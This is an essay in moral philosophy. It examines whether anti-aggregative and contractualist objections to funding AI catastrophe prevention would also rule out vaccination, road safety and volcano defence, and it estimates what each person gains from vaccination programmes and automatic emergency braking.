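# Whether Anti-Aggregative Objections to Catastrophe Prevention Would Also Condemn Public Health and Safety Policy

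## Individual claims, aggregation and two ways of counting risk

Aggregation means adding up what is at stake for different people, so that many small stakes can outweigh a large one. Defenders of anti-aggregative views in moral philosophy forbid, or at least limit, aggregation in deciding whom to help. They hold that it is wrong to leave one person to die in order to spare other people a headache each, however many people would be spared. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total well-being it produces, hold that sparing enough people a headache would justify leaving the one person to die.

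Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues from anti-aggregative premises that a donor who could save a few dying patients should not spend the money on preventing an AI catastrophe instead, where it would slightly lower the risk of death for each of a vast number of people. But many ordinary government policies also slightly lower many people's risks, including vaccination programmes, road safety rules, asteroid detection and nuclear regulation. Curran herself raises the worry that the same reasoning would condemn these policies, conceding in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that the projects she argues against can look a lot like existing public health policy. Whether anyone can keep both the objection and the policies depends on exactly how anti-aggregative views count people's interests and how they treat risk.

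### One death against many small harms

Curran starts with a case she calls Late Train. A bystander sees an unconscious man lying on the track ahead of a large driverless train. The train will kill him unless she pulls a nearby lever that works the brake, which would make every passenger somewhat late. Curran assumes that the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. A long enough train might carry people who need urgent care, or so many workers that their delay would damage an economy. Curran asks the reader to set such effects aside and weigh only the burden of being late on each passenger.

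The better-known example of this type is the Transmitter Room, from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks, though his injury will not get worse if he waits. Rescuing him now would mean switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

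Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that this verdict matches commonly held moral convictions. One reader replied that rescuing Jones spares him a harm, while the viewers merely miss a benefit, so someone who cares more about harms than benefits could side with Jones without rejecting aggregation. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, avoids this difficulty with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Both options prevent harm, and many people still find it obvious that Ann should be saved.

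Intuitions about enormous numbers may be unreliable, so opponents of aggregation also offer reasons for the verdict. One is that nobody experiences the sum. Francis (2024) explains this thought in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. If the train stops, a million passengers are each a little late, but no one suffers a harm as large as the total. On this view, weighing the passengers' combined objection against the man's objection to dying treats their delays as if one person suffered them all. John Rawls made the more general objection that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. The argument needs care, because nobody experiences the sum of five deaths either, yet most people think five deaths matter more than one.

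The other reason, which Curran takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, is respect. Citing a great many passengers' late arrivals as a reason to let a man die fails to take seriously what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about how much respect demands here. On a strict reading, the bystander should not even consider the passengers' lateness while she decides. On a looser one, she may consider it as long as it is no part of her reason for letting the man die. On either reading, whether a choice is disrespectful seems to depend on how the harms compare. It is hard to see how rescuing ten people from quadriplegia, instead of one person from death, would insult the person who dies.

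Neither reason commits anyone to a view about which outcome is better. A person can grant that a million late arrivals are together worse than one death and still hold that the bystander must stop the train. Curran distinguishes philosophers who deny that small harms ever add up to something worse than a death, which is a claim about value, from those who deny only that the sum settles what we ought to do. The dispute over catastrophe prevention is about what we ought to do. Curran is willing to grant that work on the far future would, in expectation, do far more good than the alternatives, but she denies that an obligation follows.

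### Claims, and when they add up

The basic unit in this debate is the claim, which is a person's reason for or against an option based on how it would affect her own well-being. Many writers call it a complaint. A person has a claim whenever she would be better off under one available option than under another, and the more she stands to gain or lose, the stronger her claim. Claims compete when no option satisfies them all.

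The most prominent theory built on such claims is Scanlon's contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Scanlon places two restrictions on the grounds for rejection. Under the restriction to personal reasons, people may object only to what a principle does to them. They may not object that it would lower total well-being or sacrifice something of impersonal value. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples of impersonal value. Scanlon holds that such considerations lie outside the part of morality concerned with what people owe to one another, though he does not deny that they matter.

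Under the restriction to single individuals, each person may object only on her own behalf. A passenger on the late train may object to her own lateness, but not on behalf of everyone aboard. The two restrictions must be held together, because if anyone could complain about the total, a single person's objection would bring aggregation back.

Scanlon's personal reasons cover somewhat more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person who receives a burden loses equally under both, but she has an extra objection to the racial principle because of how it treats her. Most of the argument about catastrophe and public health leaves out such objections and measures claims by well-being only.

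With claims restricted in this way, the natural method of deciding is pairwise comparison. The decision-maker compares individual claims two at a time and rejects the option opposed by the strongest one. In Late Train, she compares the man's claim with each passenger's in turn. His is always stronger, so the number of passengers makes no difference. The passengers need not think of themselves as outvoted, because a reasonable person gives up her objection when she sees that every alternative would burden somebody else far more.

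Pairwise comparison ends in a tie when the competing claims are equal. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have equally strong claims to be saved from drowning. Some contractualists accept that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Others think one of the five could object that a coin toss treats her as though she were not there. She could say that one other swimmer's claim is enough to balance the sixth's, so hers should make a difference. This argument uses numbers to break ties without adding claims together, although critics doubt that it really avoids aggregation.

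Tie-breaking does not help when the claims differ slightly. The encyclopedia draws an example from Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The single person has a stronger claim than any one of the million, so pairwise comparison favours her. A contractualist can accept this result, but many philosophers who agree about the late train cannot. They look for a rule that ignores headaches and lateness but lets grave harms add up.

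That rule is partial aggregation, which lets decision-makers add claims together only if each is strong enough relative to the largest competing claim. A claim that is strong enough is called relevant to its competitor. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, shows the rule's appeal with a pair of choices. In one, a rescuer can save a single person from death or some larger number from paralysis. In the other, the rescuer can save the one person or spare many people a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis should win and that no number of headaches should. Scanlon himself wrote similarly of harms serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, though how the idea fits into his contractualism is a difficult question. Mann (2026) calls the position the Relevance View and describes it as a middle ground between accepting and rejecting aggregation.

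The most influential version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. In outline it works as follows:

1. Give everyone whose well-being is at stake a claim, stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it.
2. Find the strongest claim on the competing side, and discard any claim that is too weak relative to it.
3. Add up the claims that remain on each side, weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum.

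For example, suppose a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against paralysis 40 and a claim against a headache 0.01, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Three claims against paralysis then outweigh one claim against death, by 120 to 100. Ten million claims against headaches would total 100,000, but they are not added together because each falls below the threshold of 10. The result depends on where the threshold lies, and philosophers disagree about how to find it, particularly for claims against a small risk of death.

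Whether a claim is relevant depends on the claim it competes with, so choices between pairs of options can form a cycle. Tomlin stipulates that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that a mild impairment is not relevant to death. A rescuer following the rule would then prevent ten severe impairments over one death, a hundred mild impairments over ten severe ones, and yet one death over a hundred mild impairments. This cycle is hard to accept as a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Tomlin finds it much less troubling in a theory about which of two available options to choose, which gives partial aggregationists a further reason to limit their view to what we ought to do.

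Pairwise comparison and partial aggregation are both anti-aggregative in the relevant sense, and non-contractualists can hold such views too.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

In all these cases the decision-maker knows what will happen to whom. Policymakers seldom know this, and a claim against a risk of death might be very weak or very strong, depending on how one describes the person who holds it.

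Judging an option ex ante means asking how it changes each particular person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The claimants could be listed by name, and each has a claim equal to the difference the option makes to her expected well-being. Judging it ex post means considering the claims of whoever will turn out to suffer or benefit, under a description such as "the person who would die without treatment", even if nobody knows whom the description fits. Her claim is against death itself, discounted by how unlikely it is that the option will make the difference between her death and her survival. Ex post judgements, like ex ante ones, are made before the outcome is known.

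Curran's case Side Effects shows how much the two ways of counting risk can differ. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. Without treatment, exactly one of them will die, and there is no way to find out who. A pill would remove the risk, but it causes nausea in everyone who takes it. The nausea is far less bad than the disease, but for each person it outweighs the benefit of escaping her own small risk. Curran gives that risk as 0.001 per cent, but one in a million is 0.0001 per cent, which makes the pill's expected benefit to each person even smaller.

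Suppose that a person loses 1,000,000 units of well-being if she dies of the disease and 2 if she has the nausea. Ex ante, each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death without the pill, which is an expected loss of 1 unit, and loses 2 for certain with it, so she is better off refusing. There are therefore a million small claims against the pill and none for it.

Ex post, someone loses 1,000,000 units if nobody takes the pill, and her claim is not discounted because her death is certain. If everyone takes it, nobody loses more than 2. Her claim defeats any claim against nausea in pairwise comparison. It also wins under partial aggregation, provided that nausea is as trivial compared with death as a headache is. Plain addition goes against the pill, since the nausea totals 2,000,000 units, but an ex post opponent of aggregation favours it, even though every recipient has reason to refuse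 it given her own prospects.

Both answers have some appeal. Johann Frick, the leading defender of ex ante contractualism, distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that they will die. In Side Effects, we know only that someone will die. Rüger doubts that this distinction has the moral importance Frick gives it. Scanlon favoured ex post justification in his 1998 book but later changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now prefer either the ex ante approach or some mixture of the two. The choice between ex ante and ex post justification is separate from the choice between pairwise comparison and partial aggregation, so there are four positions to examine, and an argument against catastrophe prevention that works for one of them may fail for another.

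Side Effects fixes the number of deaths at exactly one, which real hazards rarely do. The number of deaths an ex post reasoner can expect depends on how the risk is spread among the people who face it. If the risk is independent, one person's falling ill doesn't change anyone else's chances. In a large population, some deaths are then nearly certain, though no one can say in advance who will die. A correlated risk, which Curran calls dependent, strikes everyone exposed to it or no one. For example, a volcano above a city either erupts and kills the inhabitants or doesn't erupt and kills no one.

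## The case against catastrophe prevention and the reductio it invites

Curran tests all four positions on a case she calls Catastrophic Risk. A philanthropist named Arthur has enough money for one of two projects. He could pay for a procedure for ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment. All ten will certainly die without it and will almost certainly survive with it. Or he could fund AI security research. Everyone in a country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI-related catastrophe during their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk to five in ten million.

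Someone who adds claims together would fund the research. A one-in-a-million risk to 100 million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and halving the risk prevents 50. The medical procedure saves ten people, so the research saves 40 more in expectation.

Pairwise comparison favours the patients. Judged ex ante, each patient stands to gain near-certain survival in place of certain death, and each citizen a reduction of five in ten million in her risk of dying. If death deprives a person of 1,000,000 units of well-being, as in Side Effects, a patient's claim has a strength of almost 1,000,000 and a citizen's has a strength of 0.5. Arthur compares a patient with each citizen in turn, and the patient wins all 100 million comparisons by the same margin. A population a thousand times larger would raise the expected number of lives saved to 50,000 without changing any of the comparisons. Even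 a person facing nausea, a loss of 2 units on this scale, would have a stronger claim to Arthur's money than any citizen has.

Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients. She argues that partial aggregation leads to the same conclusion, and that ex post reasoning does too, because Arthur cannot reasonably expect to save anyone from a catastrophe that will very probably never happen. If she is right, all four positions imply that it would be wrong for him to fund the research instead.

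### What makes the citizens' claims weak

Arthur's donation would protect people alive now, but Curran uses the case as a model of spending on people who will live a thousand or even a hundred thousand years from now. Her target is longtermism, roughly the view that we should often choose whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Longtermists rely on the size of that future population. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more on a very conservative calculation, and they consider a quadrillion more reasonable. With so many people, even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects is enormously valuable in total, but pairwise comparison gives the total no weight.

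Curran argues that future people's claims are weak because we can do so little to change their odds. She grants that they have claims to our help just as living people do. She also sets aside the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of saying that an action harms or benefits future people when it also determines who will exist. Her argument doesn't require a low antecedent risk, which is the probability of the harm before anyone acts to prevent it. Even if a far-future catastrophe were very likely, each person would have only a weak claim to a donation that barely changed its probability.

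The argument therefore doesn't apply to some spending on the far future. Curran's example is money left in trust, which might benefit later generations with high probability. She also allows that if future people face a large antecedent risk, their poor prospects might give their claims extra weight, though she leaves that question open. She discusses only reasons of beneficence (reasons to help others), and a person might also have self-interested reasons to support the same projects.

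Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, reaches a similar conclusion using two real organisations. Sarah has a million dollars to donate. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to extremely poor families, would use it to directly benefit about a thousand households. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, would offer a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of a vast number of future people. Heikkinen holds that the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour GiveDirectly, provided that the research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. Without that limit, these views would favour sacrificing any number of unidentified people to help one identified person, which Heikkinen regards as unacceptable.

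Because the argument depends on how much a donation changes the odds, a person could accept Curran's moral premises and still fund AI research if she thought the change was large. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, concludes that contractualists should prefer charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets, to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. But it concedes that even a contractualist should prefer AI work if an AI catastrophe is likely enough to kill people now living and a donor can reduce the risk by enough. Fischer and his collaborator doubt that most people hold such views about the odds.

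The same objection applies to any project that helps each beneficiary by slightly improving her odds, whether or not the project concerns AI or the future.

### From AI research to volcanoes

Curran gives another example in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. In Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. The same resources could instead pay for a treatment that is almost certain to cure one man who already has the disease. Giving everyone the pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But each recipient's risk of death would fall by only one in 20,000, so ex ante pairwise comparison favours treating the man.

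The pill's resemblance to existing public health policy gives critics a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by deriving something unacceptable from it:

1. The anti-aggregative view tells us to prefer a large individual claim to any number of tiny risk reductions.
2. Accepted safety policies consist of tiny risk reductions, and they compete with large individual claims.
3. Funding those policies is permissible and often required.
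4. So the view is false.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that governments should drop the policies and help the people with large claims. Premise 3 denies this.

Curran states the problem most sharply in a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano stands above a city of ten million people, and there is a 0.05 per cent chance that it will erupt and kill them all. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger. In a faraway city, a patient named Donald has an illness that will kill him unless he receives an expensive treatment. The government can afford the engineering project or Donald's treatment, but not both.

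The engineering project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and Donald's treatment would save one. The project lowers each person's risk a thousand times as much as the AI research does in Catastrophic Risk, where the ratio of expected lives saved is only five to one. Yet pairwise comparison still favors Donald, because his claim is 2,000 times as strong as any resident's. Switching to ex post reasoning doesn't obviously justify the project either, because the residents' risks are correlated.

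Curran calls this "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite". She proposes two ways to justify disaster prevention without justifying longtermist work on catastrophes, but does not claim that they remove the difficulty. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she admits that her argument can also be used against the anti-aggregative view. A reader convinced that Arthur must treat the patients has a reason to give up longtermism, while one convinced that governments may guard against natural disasters has a reason to give up the anti-aggregative view. Curran finds both convictions plausible and suggests that there may be no moral theory that can consistently respect both.

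### Forbidden, outranked or merely optional

Critics who say that the view condemns the volcano project could mean three things. The strongest charge is that the view forbids the project, so a government would act wrongly if it built the defences and left Donald untreated. A milder charge is that the view ranks the project below rescuing Donald. His claim would then give the government a stronger reason than any resident's claim does, but the government might still be permitted to act on the residents' claims. The mildest charge is that the view does not require the project, so a government that left the volcano alone would wrong nobody.

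Curran's reading of premise 1 supports the charge that the view forbids the project. She holds that anti-aggregative views oblige Arthur to treat the patients, and that contractualism makes many investments in the far future impermissible. In contractualist terms, Donald could reasonably reject any principle that allowed the government to pass him over, since he would lose far more than anyone else. A defender who wants premise 1 only to rank claims has to separate the question of whose claim is strongest from that of what to do. This concedes a lot, because pairwise comparison was meant to answer both questions together.

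Premise 2 contains two assertions, which support different charges. One is that safety policies reduce each person's risk only slightly. If so, the claims in favour of the policies are weaker than a dying patient's, which is enough to rank the policies below rescue but not to show that funding them is wrong. To show that, critics also need the other assertion, that large claims compete with the policies, because a weak claim loses only to a stronger one.

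Premise 3 also combines two thoughts: that governments may fund safety policies, and that they often must, even instead of a rescue. The first conflicts with the view only if the view forbids such policies. The second conflicts with it on all three versions of the charge, because a view that forbids these policies, ranks them below rescue or leaves them optional does not require them in place of rescue. Critics who rely on the modest judgement that protecting the city is permissible must therefore show that the view forbids it. If they show only that the view does not require protection, they must defend the bolder judgement that a government has to protect the city and let Donald die.

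Curran writes that governments seem morally obligated to attend to natural disasters even when this diverts resources from people at high risk of serious harm, but she requires a minimally plausible theory only to permit this. The appeal to permission is safer, because a reader might be unsure whether the city's defences should come before Donald and still find it incredible that building them would be wrong.

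### When a stronger claim competes

Some versions of the reductio don't involve competing claims. In a 2019 paper on longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill answered the suggestion that small benefits are irrelevant to what we ought to do with the examples of a person in wartime Britain deciding whether to fight, a voter, a protester and someone reducing her carbon footprint. None of these people can expect to benefit any other individual more than slightly. Greaves and MacAskill said that in at least some such cases they are still obliged to act.

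Heikkinen answers that these examples misread the view. If voting meant leaving a person to die, the voter should save the person instead, but an ordinary election involves no such choice, so the small benefits of voting still count. The same reply applies to much safety spending. On the scale used above, each resident of the city under the volcano has a claim of 500 units to the engineering project. If the alternative were a new concert hall, or a tax cut worth a few units to each taxpayer, nobody's claim against the project would be as strong as a resident's claim for it. An anti-aggregative government would then have to build the defences.

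So the anti-aggregative view condemns a policy only where a stronger claim competes with it, and critics need to show that this happens often. Francis provides some evidence, pointing out that a government might have to divide a limited budget between life-saving medical care and preparation for an unlikely pandemic, and that voters might ask whether money that could save lives today should go to civil defence against nuclear war.

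How often such conflicts arise also depends on how one describes the choice. A transport minister comparing two road schemes may not have the option of saving a dying patient. But if the treasury could move her money to a hospital, every patient who goes untreated for lack of funds has a claim that competes with both schemes. On that broader description, nearly every policy that spreads small reductions in risk over many people competes with someone's stronger claim. A defender of the anti-aggregative view who prefers the narrower description must explain why a patient loses her claim because another department would have to pay.

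### Critics of the argument for bednets

Barbara Fried (2015) made a broader objection in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, before the debate about longtermism began. She argued that many of the principles contractualists propose amount to aggregation under another name, and that the rest work only for a handful of unusual cases. These remaining principles, she argued, "would rule out all action" if contractualists extended them to the ordinary, lawful activities that impose some risk on other people. Because her objection concerns imposing risk, it would apply to driving as well as to funding road safety. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, likewise objected that ex ante contractualism has far-reaching implications that sceptics about aggregation would find very hard to accept.

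A more specific version of the objection appeared in the discussion of the Rethink Priorities post in 2023. Fischer and his co-author extend the contractualist's preference for preventing one grave harm over many trivial ones to probabilities. In their example, Amy has a 0.5 probability of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a probability of 0.01. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy would save half a life, but they say that for an ex ante contractualist, Amy's claim probably prevails. They argue that bednets improve some people's chances by much more than work on extinction risk improves anyone's, so bednets should take priority.

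One commenter argued that this reasoning also counts against funding bednets. In the commenter's example, a rare disease is almost certain to kill a woman named Mary, painfully, and curing her would cost about a billion dollars, or roughly three dollars for each of some 330 million Americans. Losing three dollars is trivial beside Mary's death, so a contractualist seems to have to make everyone pay. But three dollars is also close to the price of a bednet. A child without a net might have a 50 per cent chance of catching malaria and a 0.3 per cent chance of dying from it, so no such child has a claim nearly as strong as Mary's. A contractualist would apparently have to cure Mary even though spending the same billion dollars on bednets might save tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

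Bednets are an awkward case for Fischer because the contractualist was supposed to fund them instead of AI research. They are also a standard public health measure, and they fit premise 2 closely. Someone who buys enough of them will almost certainly save many lives but cannot say in advance whose.

Another commenter removed the remaining uncertainty about how many people would die. Two missiles are circling the earth, and we can shoot down only one. The first will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a large field. The second will kill 1,000 people, who could be anyone living in the world's large cities. On the ex ante view, Bob has by far the strongest claim, because each city dweller has only a slight chance of being among the 1,000. The commenter thought it obvious that we should stop the second missile, and observed that the ex ante view would still favor Bob if that missile were going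 to kill a billion people. Francis makes the same objection to the ex ante view in print and regards it as decisive.

A third criticism concerned the search for better policies. Suppose an official is about to help one person, A, for certain, and is considering whether to investigate B and C too. If investigating would give each of the three a one-in-three chance of receiving the help, A's chance would fall by about 67 percentage points, while B's and C's would each rise by about 33. Since A would lose more than either of the others would gain, contractualism apparently implies that the official should not investigate. The commenter who proposed this was unsure whether it was fair to contractualists, who might recognise other reasons for deliberating.

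Fischer replied, among other things, that he had defended only the conditional claim that if contractualism is true, bednets take priority over work on extinction risk. He expected most readers to doubt contractualism and hoped to persuade them that anyone who gives it some credence should not direct all resources to extinction risk. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the case of Mary is an objection to the conditional itself. If contractualists should fund a billion-dollar cure before bednets, then contractualism doesn't support putting bednets first either. Fischer partly answered this objection by suggesting that we apply contractualism only to the options a philanthropist seriously considers, which seldom include a billion-dollar cure for one person. Governments are less able to use this reply, because their options often include expensive treatments for identified patients.

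He also endorsed another commenter's suggestion, based on Voorhoeve's partial aggregation, that claims against death are relevant to one another. The commenter added that this could hold however small the probabilities were. Many 0.3 per cent chances of death could then together outweigh Mary's near-certain death. But if probability doesn't affect relevance, the claims of the 100 million people in Catastrophic Risk also add up, and their 50 expected deaths outweigh the ten patients' deaths. To defend the bednets without also defending the AI research, a contractualist would need a threshold between 0.3 per cent and 0.00005 per cent, and a reason for placing it there. The 0.05 per cent risk from the volcano and the 0.005 per cent risk in Chancy Treatment both fall within that range.

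Elsewhere in the discussion, Fischer suggested that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts. This would weaken Mary's claim to a billion dollars, but the strength of a claim would then no longer depend only on what happens to the claimant. The obvious explanation of why a large expense matters is that the money could do a great deal for many other people, and pairwise comparison was meant to exclude that kind of consideration.

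Fischer admitted that he was strongly inclined to save the greater number in the missiles case and similar ones. He called the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". Every moral theory has terrible implications, he said, and he would rather draw on several imperfect theories than follow one consistently to conclusions he finds horrifying. His critic answered that a theory with this implication deserves almost no weight, and that no defender of the ex ante view seemed willing to accept it outright. Fischer's position is a reasonable way to make decisions under moral uncertainty, but it gives a contractualist no explanation of why the second missile should be stopped.

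### The answers open to a defender

A defender of the anti-aggregative view can reject premise 2 by denying that accepted policies share the structure of Catastrophic Risk. The policies might reduce each person's risk by more than critics suppose, especially over a lifetime, or they might compete with fewer large claims. Someone who reasons ex post could say that a government can reasonably expect a vaccination programme to save somebody's life, whereas Arthur cannot expect this of his donation. Curran answers Natural Disaster in a similar way. To keep objecting to AI catastrophe prevention, the defender must still identify a real difference between it and the accepted policies.

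Accepting the verdict means giving up premise 3. Fischer came close to this when a commenter on the Rethink Priorities post asked about climate change and war between great powers. He found it plausible that we don't owe it to anyone to address climate change when we could instead help starving children or people with serious preventable diseases. He admitted that contractualism may not require such policies, but treated whether they are permissible as a separate question. The commenter still found it bizarre that people should stop working on climate change whenever they could help one identifiable person in great need. This answer is easy to apply consistently, since the objection then counts against both AI research and the accepted policies, but anyone who accepts it must give up whatever confidence they had in those policies.

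The remaining answer is to limit the view's scope so that premise 1 no longer settles what a government should do. Scanlon's contractualism covers only what people owe to one another, so it allows for other moral reasons. Heikkinen cites Frick's proposal that the strongest individual claim is only one part of what makes an act right or wrong. On such an account, the 5,000 expected deaths from the volcano could justify building the defences even though Donald has the strongest claim. But the 50 expected deaths in Catastrophic Risk are the same kind of reason, so a defender who counts the volcano's deaths must either count these too or explain why five expected lives for every patient are not enough.

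## What the safety policies do for each person

Critics of the anti-aggregative view assume that accepted safety policies reduce each person's risk only slightly. Calculated from official estimates, the average person's lifetime benefit varies by a factor of several thousand across vaccination, road safety, asteroid detection and nuclear regulation, so the assumption fits some of these policies much better than others.

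### Rose's prevention paradox

In *Strategy of prevention* (1981), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the idea that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. He called this the prevention paradox. He estimated that when Britain began mass immunisation against diphtheria, doctors had to immunise roughly 600 children to save one life. Similarly, many hundreds of people must wear seat belts to prevent one death, according to Travelwest's *The prevention paradox and population strategies applied to transport*.

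Rose later illustrated the arithmetic with figures on births. Women under 30 had a 0.7 in 1,000 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, against 13.1 in 1,000 for women in their early forties. But women under 30 had 78 per cent of all babies, so they had about half of the babies with the condition, while women of 40 and over had 13 per cent. Similarly, people at ordinary risk of a disease may account for most of the deaths from it because there are so many of them. A doctor who treats only high-risk patients will not prevent those deaths. Rose calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30 per cent, though few individuals would notice any difference.

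Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, illustrates the idea with a case very close to Curran's Catastrophic Risk. Each of 300 million people has a two-in-ten-million chance of dying from a disease, and a policy halves that risk. The policy prevents 30 deaths in expectation, but it lowers each person's risk of death by only as much as an average car trip raises the average American's.

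Rose's own concern was largely practical. He thought that people act for substantial and immediate rewards, so they are hard to interest in a measure that will probably make no difference to them. He also warned that a small risk can easily cancel a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate, fatal complications occurred in only about one patient in 1,000 a year, but the drug seems to have killed more people than it saved.

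Neither concern involves anyone like Donald, the dying patient who needs the money that would protect a city from its volcano. Thompson (2016) argues in *Rose's Prevention Paradox* that the important feature of the paradox is that the costs and benefits fall on the same individuals. A driver, for example, puts up with a seat belt for her own safety. But the paradox can also describe a choice between different people. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, describes a conflict between protecting those at greatest risk and doing the most for the population's health, such as when deciding whom to vaccinate first against COVID-19. Only this kind of conflict helps the critics of anti-aggregative views.

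### Two vaccines compared

The benefits of childhood vaccination as a whole are not tiny. In *Health and Economic Benefits of Routine Childhood Immunizations*, Zhou, Jatlaoui and colleagues (2024) estimated that nine vaccines will prevent 1,129,000 deaths over the lifetimes of the 117 million children born in the United States between 1994 and 2023, or about one death for every 100 children. A reduction of one percentage point in a person's risk of death is 20,000 times the reduction that Arthur's donation to AI research gives a citizen in Catastrophic Risk.

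Most of this benefit comes from the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It prevents about 782,000 of the deaths, or one for every 150 children, and nearly all of these are from diphtheria. Britain's history makes that scale believable. In 1940, the year it began offering the diphtheria vaccine free to children nationwide, Britain had more than 46,000 cases and 2,480 deaths. *Vaccinating Britain* (Millward 2019) reports that by 1950 these had fallen to 962 cases and 49 deaths.

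The vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, offers far less protection against death than the diphtheria vaccine. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it has prevented about 400 deaths. American doctors have given it routinely only since 2006, and roughly 70 million children have been born since then, so it has prevented about one death for every 175,000 children. Death from rotavirus is a remote possibility for an American child, about a thousand times less likely than the deaths that the diphtheria vaccine prevents.

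The rotavirus vaccine also prevents about 819,000 hospital stays, one for every 86 children. A child therefore has a stronger claim to the vaccine than she would if it only prevented deaths. Her claim is still much weaker than a dying patient's, but a critic who wants an example of a negligible benefit should consider more than deaths.

These estimates depend on guesses about how common each disease would be without vaccines. Zhou and colleagues used rates from the years before vaccination, and they acknowledge that better hygiene and other factors might have reduced some of the diseases anyway. This doubt applies most to the diphtheria figure, because few American doctors have seen a case in decades. Even if diphtheria had disappeared without a vaccine, the vaccines against the other diseases would still prevent about one death for every 310 children.

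A cruder British calculation gives a similar total. The UK Health Security Agency's *Estimated annual deaths and hospitalisations prevented by routine childhood immunisation, England, 2026* (2026) subtracts the deaths each disease causes now from the deaths it caused before its vaccine was introduced. The difference is 4,960 deaths a year, including 2,724 from diphtheria. England has about 570,000 births a year, so the programme prevents about one death for every 115 children born. The agency warns that it has not adjusted for population growth or improvements in medical care, and offers the total only as a rough indication.

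The comparison in each case is between having a vaccination programme and having none. A parent deciding about one child faces a different comparison, because other children's immunity already protects hers. Measles killed about 95 people a year in England before vaccination and kills about one a year now, so an unvaccinated child has very little risk of dying from it as long as nearly everyone else is vaccinated. A government deciding whether to keep the programme should count the large benefit, since the old risks could return if the programme ended. If it is deciding whether to spend a little more to raise coverage from 94 to 95 per cent, the benefit to each person may be small again.

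How much a vaccine does for a person also depends on where she lives. Giubilini and Savulescu (2019), in *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom*, report that measles kills about one in 5,000 of the people it infects in rich countries and as many as one in 100 in poor ones. A child in a poor country can therefore have a claim to the vaccine fifty times as strong as that of a child in a rich country, even if she is no more likely to catch the disease.

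The person with the strongest claim to a vaccine may gain far more from it than the average beneficiary. An official who knows which children are frail, or which neighbourhood has an outbreak, may find claims to vaccination much stronger than one in 150. Dividing deaths by population shows only what the policy offers someone we know nothing specific about.

### Brakes that work by themselves

The benefits of road safety measures also vary widely in size. Giubilini and Savulescu cite an official American estimate that seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45 per cent. They also cite an estimate that a seat-belt law could save 10 to 20 people a year in New Hampshire, the only American state that does not require adults to wear seat belts. The state has about 1.4 million people, so that would reduce the average resident's annual risk of death by about one in 100,000. The benefit would be greater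 for people who now drive unbelted.

Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision, does less for each person. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule requiring it in all new passenger cars and light trucks from September 2029. Under the rule, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians in the dark. The main carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, arguing that the standard was impractical with available technology.

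NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000 injuries. Averaged over 340 million Americans, saving 360 lives lowers each person's annual risk of death by slightly more than one in a million, about the risk of ten average car trips. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so the rule would remove about one per cent of each person's existing risk of dying on the road. The full benefit would come only once cars that meet the standard had replaced the older ones.

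The rule's one-in-a-million reduction in risk is a yearly figure, whereas Curran states the risk in Catastrophic Risk over a lifetime. If the rule stayed in force for 80 years, it would reduce an average person's lifetime risk by about one in 12,000. That is about 170 times the benefit of Arthur's donation and somewhat more than the benefit of the pill in Chancy Treatment, which removes a one-in-20,000 risk. Comparing a yearly figure for a familiar policy with a lifetime figure for a catastrophe understates the policy's benefit by a factor of about 80.

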